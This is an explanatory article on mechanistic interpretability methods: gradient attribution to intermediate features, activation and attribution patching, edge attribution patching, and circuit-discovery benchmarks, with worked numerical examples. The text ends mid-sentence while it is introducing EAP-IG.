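# Gradient attribution to intermediate features, and auxiliary probes as approximations of the later layers

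## Intermediate features, gradients and interventions

Gradient attribution to intermediate features estimates how much a quantity computed inside a neural network contributed to the network's output. The network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and produces another, and any of these numbers can be studied this way. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) groups this problem with two others that researchers study using similar methods: finding which parts of the input mattered for an output, and which training examples did. The direct way to measure a quantity's effect is to change it and run the rest of the network again. The gradient estimates that effect with less computation, and much of the research concerns when the two methods agree.

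### Encoder, readout and target score

Cutting a network at a chosen layer divides it into an encoder, $e$, before the cut and a readout, $r$, after it. Given an input $x$, the encoder produces an activation $z = e(x)$, the vector of values at the chosen layer, and the readout maps $z$ to a score, $s = r(z)$. The cut can go anywhere, so a layer that belongs to the readout in one analysis may belong to the encoder in another.

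The target score $s$ must be a single number. Classifiers and language models output logits, one unnormalised number for each possible answer, which a final step converts into probabilities. Researchers usually use one logit, or the difference between two, as the score. An intermediate feature is a quantity inside the network that the score is attributed to. It can be a single neuron, the output of a larger component, a direction in activation space, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions).

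Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a twelve-layer vision transformer to classify pictures by the number of black squares and rectangles they contain, from one to ten. The network divides the picture into patches and represents each patch with a vector of 768 numbers. One more vector of the same size, for a "classification token", collects information about the whole picture. Every layer updates all of these vectors. If we split the network after the sixth layer, the activation is the full set of vectors at that point, and the readout is the remaining six layers plus the step that produces ten logits, one per count. For a picture with two shapes, a sensible target score is the logit for "2" minus the logit for "1".

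The language model is OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), and the task is to continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", and the score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Here the features of interest are often the outputs of the model's 144 attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, a running total at each position, so the later layers receive that output mixed with everything else in the stream.

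### The gradient and the Jacobian

Suppose one nudges a single coordinate $z_i$ of the activation and leaves the others alone. The partial derivative $\partial s/\partial z_i$ is the rate at which the score moves in response. The gradient $\nabla_z s$ collects these rates for all coordinates, so it has the same length as $z$, and for a small change $\delta$ it predicts the new score:

$$s(z+\delta) \approx s(z) + \nabla_z s \cdot \delta.$$

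The activations of two layers are both vectors, so the derivatives of one with respect to the other form a matrix. If $h$ is the activation of a later layer, the Jacobian $J$ of $h$ with respect to $z$ has the entry $\partial h_p/\partial z_q$ in row $p$ and column $q$. This entry is the rate at which $h_p$ changes as $z_q$ changes.

A tiny readout makes this concrete. Let $z$ have two coordinates, let the next layer compute $h_1 = \max(0, z_1 + 2z_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, z_1 - z_2)$, and let the score be $s = 3h_1 - h_2$. At $z = (2, 1)$ we get $h = (4, 1)$ and $s = 11$. Both units are above zero, so the Jacobian has rows $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$. The gradient of the score with respect to $h$ is $(3, -1)$. The chain rule says that the gradient one layer earlier is the transposed Jacobian times this vector,

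$$\nabla_z s = J^{\top}\, \nabla_h s = (2, 7),$$

and indeed raising $z_2$ by 0.1 lifts the score from 11 to 11.7.

In a deep network, software applies the chain rule layer by layer. It runs the network forward once, stores the activations, and then works back from the score, multiplying by one transposed Jacobian after another. The vector it holds at each layer is the gradient of the score with respect to that layer's activation, so one backward pass gives a derivative for every neuron, head and position in the network. Software doesn't need to write out the Jacobians to do this. The Jacobian of a map from one 768-number vector to another has 589,824 entries, but the backward pass needs only its product with one vector. One pass is enough because the score is a single number, whereas a full Jacobian would in general take a separate backward pass for each output coordinate.

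### Activation patching

A gradient describes very small changes. When people ask what a feature contributed they usually have a bigger change in mind, such as what the answer would have been had the feature taken another value. Activation patching makes that change and looks. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

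1. Run the network on a clean prompt, say "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, say "The Colosseum is in", and record the score.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the stored value from the clean run, let the later layers compute as usual, and record the score once more.

If "Paris" gains on "Rome" in the third run, the component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts and that the later layers act on. The same procedure works in the other direction, with a corrupted value placed in a clean run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, take that direction as their definition. In the notation used here, the effect of a component $n$ on input $x$, with a second input $x'$ as the source of the replacement, is

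$$I(n; x, x') = s\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - s(x).$$

In the tiny readout above, suppose the second input gives $z_2 = -2$. Patching in that value produces $h = (0, 4)$ and $s = -4$, an effect of $-15$. Attribution patching estimates this effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in $z_2$, which gives $7 \times (-3) = -21$. The estimate differs from the actual effect because $h_1$ reaches zero partway through the change and stays there.

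Patching is the reference measurement because it runs the real readout on the changed activation, without assuming a linear response. It requires one forward pass for every component and every prompt pair. Patching all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 500 prompts, about the number Zhang and Nanda averaged over, takes 72,000 patched runs, which is manageable for a model this small.

Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Patching each one would take a month for one prompt pair, even at a thousand forward passes a second, which would be generous for a model of that size. Patching the connections between components one by one takes another forward pass for each connection. One can patch whole layers first and look more closely only at those that show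 an effect, but a layer-wide result does not show which neuron was responsible. Kramár and colleagues instead obtain a gradient estimate for every component from two forward passes and one backward pass. They then patch only the components with the largest estimates. The usual argument for such estimates is that they narrow down which components to check by patching.

### What the reference measurement depends on

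Patching measures the effect of a particular replacement on a particular score. The experimenter chooses both, so the result is not a unique measure of the component's contribution.

The effect of an intervention depends on the replacement value. The simplest choice is zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Common alternatives are the component's average over a reference set and its value on another input. In the tiny readout, setting $z_2$ to zero changes the score by $-7$, while using the value from the second input changed it by $-15$. If a feature enters the score with weight $w$ and has the value $a$ on one input and $b$ on the other, patching changes the score by $w(b-a)$ and zeroing changes it by $-wa$. If the feature has the same value on both inputs, patching doesn't change the score,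 however much the score depends on the feature. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) contains a theorem that patching and ablation depend on generally unrelated quantities and that neither bounds the other without further assumptions.

A well-chosen second input makes activation patching precise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from the Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates those that register the language. Neither pair will reveal a component that treats both prompts in the pair alike.

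The way an input is corrupted also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a name in the John-and-Mary sentences for the other name with adding random noise to the network's representation of it, and found that the two methods identified different heads. They suspect the noise is the problem. On clean sentences, the heads that copy the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they do the same with the names' roles exchanged, but after noise they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), so the network is no longer doing the task in its usual way. The evidence is tentative, as they acknowledge, but it is a good reason to prefer replacements that the network could have produced on a real input.

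When components work together, restoring one in a corrupted run can give a different result from corrupting it in a clean run. Suppose a later component fires only if A and B are both intact. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, the pattern reverses. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that restoring tests whether a component is sufficient and corrupting tests whether it is necessary. If restoring a component leaves the output unchanged, the component may still encode the relevant information but have an effect only in combination with another. *PatchLens* (2026), an account of these methods for non-experts, should therefore be read with caution where it takes an unchanged output to mean that the information was encoded elsewhere.

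Using probability as the score can miss components that work against the right answer when that answer is already unlikely. GPT-2 small contains two heads that push against the right name. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the average probability of that name was already down to 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, and probability revealed only one of the two. The logit difference has no such floor and revealed both. It is also closer to linear in what the components add to the residual stream, which suits gradients. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most among the common scores, but note that a patch that merely damages the network can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

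The measured effect of an intervention may reveal little about the feature's content. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced the output of whole blocks in several image classifiers with its average. They then repeated the experiment with the same perturbation scrambled across channels, which keeps its size and place but removes its relation to what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, a hybrid of attention and another sequence-processing design, the scrambled version reduced accuracy almost exactly as much as the real one. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, the real version reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the scrambled one. The MambaVision result is partly due to the small effect of replacing any single block in that model, about a third of a point on average. Accuracy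 is also a coarse measure, and small effects of content did remain in log-probability. Still, a gradient estimate that reproduced the MambaVision figures perfectly would mostly measure how sensitive the model is to disruption at each position.

### Encoding and use

Researchers usually test whether a layer encodes a concept with a concept probe, a small classifier trained to detect the concept from the layer's activation. The probe's accuracy depends on the encoder but not on the readout, so replacing the readout would leave it unchanged. Whether the network uses the concept does depend on the readout, so the probe's accuracy doesn't establish it. The same concern applies to auxiliary classifiers, which are small models trained on activations to predict the task label or the network's own output.

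In the counting network, how well a probe can read the count from a vector can differ greatly from how much that vector affects the prediction. In the final layers, probes recover the count from the patches that contain shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those vectors does not change the prediction. The logits come from the classification token, so after the last exchange between positions, the other vectors cannot affect the score and the gradient there is exactly zero. In the middle layers, a probe recovers the count only weakly from the same patches, but moving the vector for a square that appears in both pictures from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changes the prediction from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang found this pattern across 20 pairs of pictures, using one synthetic dataset and one trained network.

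A similar pattern appears in language models. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had Meta's 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B take part in conversations with partners of differing expertise. A probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8, with accuracy 0.79 against a chance level of 0.25. Injecting the difference between two levels of expertise at that layer moved a measurement at the last layer by 0.01 of the full gap, compared with 0.86 for the same kind of injection at layer 36. Some of that rise is expected because a later injection passes through fewer layers before the measurement. The last-layer measurement also relied on a probe, at a depth where expertise had become hard to decode. The transition appeared in the same region in a check that used no probe and instead measured the angle between patched and unpatched final activations, but the result comes from one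 model and 28 synthetic dialogues.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a network may use a feature even if removing it leaves performance unchanged, because a redundant copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence of such backups in language models, where later components made up for roughly 70% of the loss when an earlier one was knocked out. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that nesting depth is decodable in very small transformers trained on bracket sequences, and that removing the directions the probe found has almost no effect, but this does not establish that the networks ignore depth.

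## Estimating a feature's effect from one gradient

In the tiny readout above, attribution patching gave −21 for a patch whose actual effect was −15. The estimate comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the readout as linear near the current activation, and the error comes from the curvature this ignores. Methods for pruning networks, drawing heatmaps over images and finding the parts of a language model that perform a task all use this expansion. They differ mostly in which change to the activation they estimate the effect of.

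### The first-order estimate

Let $d$ be the change one wants to make to the activation, so that the quantity of interest is $s(z+d) - s(z)$. Now make the change gradually. Define $g(t) = s(z + td)$ and let $t$ run from 0 to 1. This reduces a function of many coordinates to a function of one number, and the chain rule gives its slope as $g'(t) = \nabla s(z+td)\cdot d$. If $g$ is smooth enough to have a second derivative, Taylor's theorem says that for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1

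$$s(z+d) - s(z) = \nabla s(z)\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, g''(\tau).$$

If we drop the last term, the estimate is the dot product of the gradient and the change. The dropped term grows with the square of the change's size, so doubling $d$ roughly quadruples the error where the curvature is nearly constant.

The change also has an exact expression, as the integral of the slope:

$$s(z+d) - s(z) = \int_0^1 \nabla s(z+td)\cdot d \;\, dt.$$

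The actual effect is therefore the step times the average gradient along the path, and the estimate uses the gradient at the starting point instead. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write occlusion (setting one feature to zero and rerunning the network) as a step times an average gradient. Integrated gradients, which the next section covers, improves the estimate by sampling the gradient at several points on the path.

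To credit a single neuron, let $d$ change only that neuron's coordinate. For a direction $v$ in activation space, let $d$ be a multiple of $v$, and for an attention head let it change the whole vector that the head outputs. What remains is how far to move, and the common forms of gradient attribution correspond to different answers:

| Form | Change in the feature | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
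| Gradient | one unit upwards | $\partial s/\partial z_i$ |
| Gradient times activation | from $z_i$ to zero, with the sign reversed | $z_i \,\partial s/\partial z_i$ |
| Attribution patching | from $z_i$ to its value $z_i'$ on a second input | $(z_i' - z_i)\,\partial s/\partial z_i$ |

The sign in the second row is reversed by convention, because most people prefer to give a positive number to a feature whose removal lowers the score. Gradient times activation gives zero for a feature that is zero on the current input, and attribution patching gives zero for a feature that has the same value on both inputs. The plain gradient can be large in both cases because it doesn't measure how active the feature is.

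### A worked example

Suppose the score depends on one feature $a$ through $s(a) = \tanh(a)$, an S-shaped curve that is steep at $a = 0$ and flattens as the score approaches 1. On the input being explained, $a = 2$ and the score is 0.964. Removing the feature sets $a$ to 0 and the score to 0, so the actual change is −0.964.

The derivative of $\tanh(a)$ is $1 - \tanh^2(a)$, which at $a = 2$ equals $1 - 0.929 = 0.071$. The step is $d = -2$, so the estimate is $0.071 \times (-2) = -0.141$, about 15% of the actual change. The feature is responsible for the entire score, but the curve is almost flat at $a = 2$, where the gradient is taken.

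Now suppose $a$ starts at 0 and increases to 2. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is +2, while the actual change is +0.964. For the same two activations, the first calculation underestimates the effect by a factor of nearly seven and the second overestimates it by a factor of about two. The average slope between them is 0.482, which multiplied by 2 gives the right answer, but the slope at either endpoint is far from that average.

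The same gradient gives a much more accurate estimate over a short step. Changing the activation from 2 to 1.9 changes the score by −0.0078, and the estimate is −0.0071. Removing a feature is rarely a short step, and patching it is a short step only if the two inputs produce similar activations.

### Pruning and Grad-CAM

Gradient times activation originated in work on shrinking networks. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1989) wanted to know how much a network's training error would rise if a unit were removed. They multiplied each unit's output $a$ by a gate $\alpha$, which is 1 when the unit is present and 0 when it is removed. Removing each unit in turn would have required measuring the error again each time, so they estimated this from the derivative of the error $E$ with respect to the gate at $\alpha = 1$. Because the later layers receive $\alpha a$, this derivative equals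 $a\,\partial E/\partial a$. They used the absolute error because the derivative of a squared error shrinks towards zero as the network fits its data, which would make every unit look dispensable.

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to feature maps in convolutional networks. A feature map is the output of one filter at every location in the image. To score each map, they multiplied the gradient by the activation at each location, averaged the products over the map and took the absolute value. They removed the maps with the lowest scores first.

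Grad-CAM uses the same ingredients to draw a heatmap of the image regions that support a class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, trace it to an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks that average each feature map over all locations just before a final linear layer. In such a network the linear layer already contains a weight for each map. Grad-CAM obtains a weight for any convolutional network by averaging the gradient over the map. Writing $A_k^p$ for the value of map $k$ at location $p$, and $n$ for the number of locations,

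$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p} \frac{\partial s}{\partial A_k^{p}}, \qquad \text{heat}^{\,p} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \omega_k A_k^{p}\Big).$$

The maximum discards regions that count against the class.

If the network ends with an average and a linear layer, the gradient is the same at every location of a map, so averaging the gradients loses nothing and Grad-CAM reproduces the older method up to a constant factor. In other networks the gradient can vary by location, and the order of multiplying and averaging matters. For example, suppose a map has two locations, with activations 4 and 0 and gradients +1 and −1. Multiplying activations by gradients and then averaging, as in the pruning score, gives 2. Averaging the gradients first gives a weight of zero, so the map disappears from the heatmap even though its one active location raises the score. Grad-CAM thus assumes that a filter's activation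 has the same effect on the score at every location.

### Attribution patching

Pruning and Grad-CAM measure a feature against zero. Attribution patching measures it against another input, as activation patching does. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, developed it for language models, using a pair of prompts that differ in one detail. In his version of the John-and-Mary task, the clean prompt has John giving a bag to someone, so the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt has Mary giving the bag, so the right continuation is "John". The score is again the logit for "Mary" minus that for "John". The procedure is as follows:

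1. Run the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
3. Run backwards from the score on the corrupted prompt and store the gradient at every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply element by element with the gradient, and add up the products.

The result estimates how much the score would rise if one pasted the component's clean activation into the corrupted run. Only the last step is specific to a component, and it requires no further run of the network. Nanda estimates how much compute this saves on a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and a backward pass that uses about as much compute as two more, so it needs about 1/30,000 of the compute.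 Nanda concedes that a sensible experimenter would patch coarsely first and wouldn't run all 120,000.

Because the estimate is a sum over coordinates, estimates add up within a layer. The estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head is the sum of its estimates at each position. Estimates from different layers do not add up in this way. Suppose an early head outputs $a$, a later head reads it and outputs $b = 2a$, and the score is $s = a + b$. If the second input raises $a$ from 0 to 1, the estimate for the early head is 3, which includes its direct effect and its effect through the later head. The later head's output rises by 2, so its estimate is 2. The estimates total 5, although $s$ rises by only 3. Both estimates are exact because the example is linear, but their sum counts the path through both heads twice.

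Nanda reports that the approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream, as one would expect from an error that grows with the square of the step. He recommends using the method for exploration and then actually patching the top candidates. A missed component is therefore worse than a false alarm, because the follow-up patch will expose a false alarm, but nobody patches a component that scored near zero. The removal estimate in the tanh example is a miss of this kind.

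### Edge attribution patching

A head's score does not show where its output goes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) therefore scores edges, which are the connections between components. An edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is $u$'s contribution to what $v$ reads from the residual stream. Patching the edge changes only that contribution, so every other component still reads $u$'s original output.

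A model has many more edges than components. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head reads the residual stream through three inputs (for its queries, keys and values). The model has 28,512 edges just from heads in earlier layers to heads in later ones.

One backward pass is enough for the estimates because of how the residual stream works. The input to $v$ is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so adding a small amount to $u$'s contribution changes the input to $v$ by exactly that amount. The derivative of the score with respect to the edge therefore equals its derivative with respect to $v$'s input, whichever component the edge starts from. The score of an edge is

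$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \big(u(x') - u(x)\big)\cdot \nabla_{v\text{'s input}}\, s(x),$$

where $x$ is the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one. The first factor depends only on the sender and comes from the two forward passes. The second depends only on the receiver, and ordinary backpropagation computes it anyway. Every edge score is a dot product of two vectors that are already in memory. By the chain rule, the scores of all edges leaving $u$ add up to the attribution-patching score of $u$ itself.

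This version takes the gradient on the clean prompt and moves towards the corrupted one, the reverse of Nanda's direction. The two estimates would differ only in sign in a linear network, but in the tanh example they are −0.141 and +2.

Syed and colleagues average the absolute scores over a set of prompt pairs and keep the $k$ highest-scoring edges as the circuit, the subnetwork that performs the task. They also point out that every edge scores zero if the effect of patching is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a natural choice that measures how far the patched model's output distribution lies from the original one. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so the unpatched model sits at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. A measure such as the logit difference avoids this problem, which Mozer and Smolensky had already run into with squared error.

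### The comparison with automated circuit discovery

The paper's title refers to ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), an algorithm that patches edges one at a time and permanently removes each one if the score stays within a set tolerance. Syed and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks for which researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand: the John-and-Mary task, completing the documentation of a Python function, and producing a year later than a given one. For each method, they varied the cutoff and measured the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of hand-found edges recovered against the share of other edges wrongly included.

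Edge attribution patching had the largest area on two of the tasks, and ACDC with the Kullback–Leibler score had the largest on the third. The claim that edge attribution patching outperforms ACDC is based on its average over the three tasks and on its needing far less computation. The claim also depends on the circuits found by hand being correct, and Syed and colleagues say that these circuits are imperfect.

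The estimates themselves were poor. On the documentation task, where the model is small enough to patch every edge exactly, the estimated effects explained only 27% of the variance in the actual ones ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so an actual effect was typically about half its estimate. For the worst outliers, Syed and colleagues changed the edge's value gradually from clean to corrupted and plotted the score, which rose steeply at first and then flattened, as tanh does from zero. All of these outliers started at the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. They suggest that a blend of two embeddings is an unusual input for the later layers.

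Poor estimates can still produce a good ranking. Selecting a circuit only requires that important edges score above unimportant ones, and doubling every estimate would not change their order. ACDC's patches are exact, but its result depends on the tolerance and on which edges it has already removed. Syed and colleagues ran edge attribution patching first to discard most of the graph and then ran ACDC on what was left, which worked better than edge attribution patching alone.

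### Circuit-finding benchmarks since then

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, replaced hand-found circuits with a test of behaviour. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers the John-and-Mary task, two-digit arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. To evaluate a circuit $C$, it replaces every component outside the circuit with its value on a second input and measures how much of the full model's logit difference survives. With $m$ for the logit difference, $N$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything replaced, the faithfulness is

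$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A method has to supply circuits $C_k$ of different sizes, where $k$ is the proportion of edges the circuit keeps. The benchmark has two metrics, both computed from the curve of faithfulness $f(C_k)$ against $k$. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between this curve and 1, or $\int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.

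Some of the distances that Mueller and colleagues report are:

| How the edges are scored | GPT-2 small, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution patching towards a second input | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same, towards the average activation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
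| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average, but the plain single-gradient method was competitive. In some columns, the choice of $d$ mattered more than the choice between one gradient and several. Mueller and colleagues note that stepping towards a second input did better partly because the evaluation makes the same replacement.

Exact patching had the best result in the first column and by far the worst of the patching methods in the other two. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain these results. They also point out that exact patching, like the estimates, measures the effect of changing one edge while all the others stay intact, whereas a circuit is what remains after thousands of edges have changed together. A gradient-based circuit would therefore still have some error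 even if every single-edge estimate were perfect.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe two approaches that build on edge attribution patching and improved on the baselines. One averages the scores from three variants of edge attribution patching with those from a slower method that learns which edges to prune. On GPT-2 small and the John-and-Mary task, this raised the performance ratio to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over inputs and 1.20 for the single gradient. An edge's score can be positive on some examples and negative on others, so the second approach resamples the data, discards edges whose sign is unstable and selects among the rest. This gave the lowest or joint-lowest distance in several columns of the results, but for Llama-3.1 on multiple choice the distance was 0.45, against 0.09 for the plain method.

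A performance ratio of 2.43 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits produced more than twice the logit difference of the model they were meant to explain. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that reduce the logit difference. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces a newer method, JuntaLearner, and compares it with Matryoshka Attribution. On MIB's public test data, JuntaLearner does better on distance and Matryoshka Attribution does better on performance ratio, though most of the latter's lead comes from the part of the curve above 1. Distance is the better guide to what the model does because it counts overshoot as an error.

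The distance gives small circuits very little weight because it integrates over the proportion of edges retained. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness at every size below 5% would add only 0.05 to its total. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead compares methods at a fixed small size, the number of edges that ACDC selects. In the four larger of five models, circuits from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients kept between 2% and 15% of the full model's accuracy at that size, while ACDC's circuits kept between 79% and 99%. The gradient-based circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to be faithful. Accuracy is a stricter measure than logit difference, because a circuit that recovers most of the difference can still get the answer wrong. Even so, a low distance on MIB is not evidence that the few highest-scoring edges are the right ones.

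Gradient estimates are still the usual starting point. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends the integrated-gradients version as its default, and *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats results comparable to those of edge attribution patching as a success for its method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keeps the two-factor edge score but replaces the gradient with RelP, a different backward-pass quantity.

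### Agreement in the affine case

If the readout is affine, $s(z) = w\cdot z + b$, its gradient is $w$ at every point. The average gradient along any path then equals the gradient at the start, the second-order term is zero, and the estimate $w \cdot d$ is exact for any change $d$. For a change $d = cv$ along a direction $v$, the effect is $c\,(w\cdot v)$, so the forms can differ only in $c$.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) works this out for seven measures. Let $a = z\cdot v$ be the amount of the feature in the activation. The factor $c$ is 1 for the gradient and for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the activation. It is $a$ for gradient times activation, for integrated gradients and for actually removing the feature. It is the size of the noise when random noise is added along $v$, and $\tilde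 a - a$ when $a$ is replaced with the value $\tilde a$ from another example. Attribution patching also has the factor $\tilde a - a$. If the feature varies across inputs, each measure is zero on every input exactly when $w\cdot v = 0$, meaning the feature doesn't affect the readout.

The factor still matters when comparing features. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second. The gradient ranks the second investment higher, 10 against 1.05, because an extra dollar there adds more to the predicted capital. Gradient times input ranks the first higher, \$105,000 against \$10,000, because more of the predicted capital comes from it. Both rankings are correct, so the two methods agree up to scale for one feature on one input but can rank two features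 differently.

Networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, are piecewise affine. As long as no unit switches on or off, the estimate is exact for a step of any length. In the tiny readout, the gradient of 7 exactly predicts the change of −7 from setting $z_2$ to zero. The first unit switches off when $z_2$ reaches −1. Below that, each further decrease of 1 in $z_2$ lowers the estimate by 7 but the score by only 1.

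How close a trained network is to affine has to be measured. Ancona and colleagues tested this for input features, where the same algebra applies, by removing random sets of features and correlating the change in the output with the sum of those features' attributions. On a shallow classifier of film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to perfect, so each word contributed almost independently of the others. In a small digit classifier with tanh units, gradient times input tracked the effect of removing one feature at a time better than the other gradient-based methods did, which suggests that the units mostly operated outside the flat parts of the tanh curve. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, every gradient-based method was poor at predicting even the sign of a feature's effect.

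Interactions between features, like curvature, can make a readout non-affine. Take $s = z_1 z_2$ at $z = (1, 1)$. With $z_2$ fixed, the score is linear in $z_1$, so the estimate of −1 for removing $z_1$ is exact. The same is true for $z_2$. Removing both also changes the score by −1, but the two estimates add up to −2. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they study, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, the feature scores add up correctly for every subset of features only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot represent an interaction between two features.

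## Where a single gradient misleads, and repairs that need only first derivatives

In the tanh example, the gradient captured only about 15% of the effect of removing the feature, because it was taken at a point where the curve is almost flat. This problem is called saturation, where small changes in the feature hardly affect the score but removing the feature would change the score a lot. A gradient can also mislead when a feature's positive and negative effects nearly cancel, or when a later normalisation step rescales the activation. Repairs that need only first derivatives take gradients at more points, change how the backward pass treats certain operations, or measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the other estimates.

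### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that if two inputs differ in one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature should get some credit. Gradients can violate this requirement when the network saturates. The paper's example is the one-unit network $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ no credit, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at $x = 0$.

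Their method, integrated gradients, replaces the gradient at the input with its average along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the counterexample, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the right answer, 1. In general, the credits of all features add up to $s(x) - s(x')$. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus.

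Sundararajan and colleagues designed their formula to attribute a network's output to pixels and words, but it works equally well on an activation, with the readout in place of the whole network. If only one feature moves, from its current value to its patched value, the integral exactly equals the effect of patching it, and the only error comes from approximating the integral with a finite number of gradients.

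How large this error is depends on where one takes the gradients. One can divide the path into equal steps and use the gradient at one end of each step, or at the middle of each step. For removing the feature in the tanh example, the choices compare as follows:

| Where the gradient is taken | Number of gradients | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| At the current value, $a = 2$ | 1 | −0.141 |
| Halfway, $a = 1$ | 1 | −0.840 |
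| At both ends, $a = 2$ and $a = 0$ | 2 | −1.071 |
| At the ends of four steps, $a = 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5$ | 4 | −0.729 |
| At the midpoints of four steps, $a = 1.75, 1.25, 0.75, 0.25$ | 4 | −0.965 |
| Actual change | | −0.964 |

On a smooth curve, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the endpoint rule's error and quarters the midpoint rule's. With eight steps, the endpoint rule is still off by 0.117 here, and the midpoint rule by less than 0.001. Even a single gradient helps a lot if it is taken at the middle of the path. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the gradient at that point in its first-order analysis of patching. Computing it requires having both activations in advance and running the later layers on a blend of the two.

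### Hidden components

Integrating separately for every component would take several backward passes per component, which would give up the advantage over patching. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead blend the two inputs and let every activation in the network move at once. They call the method EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Let $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ be the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ becomes

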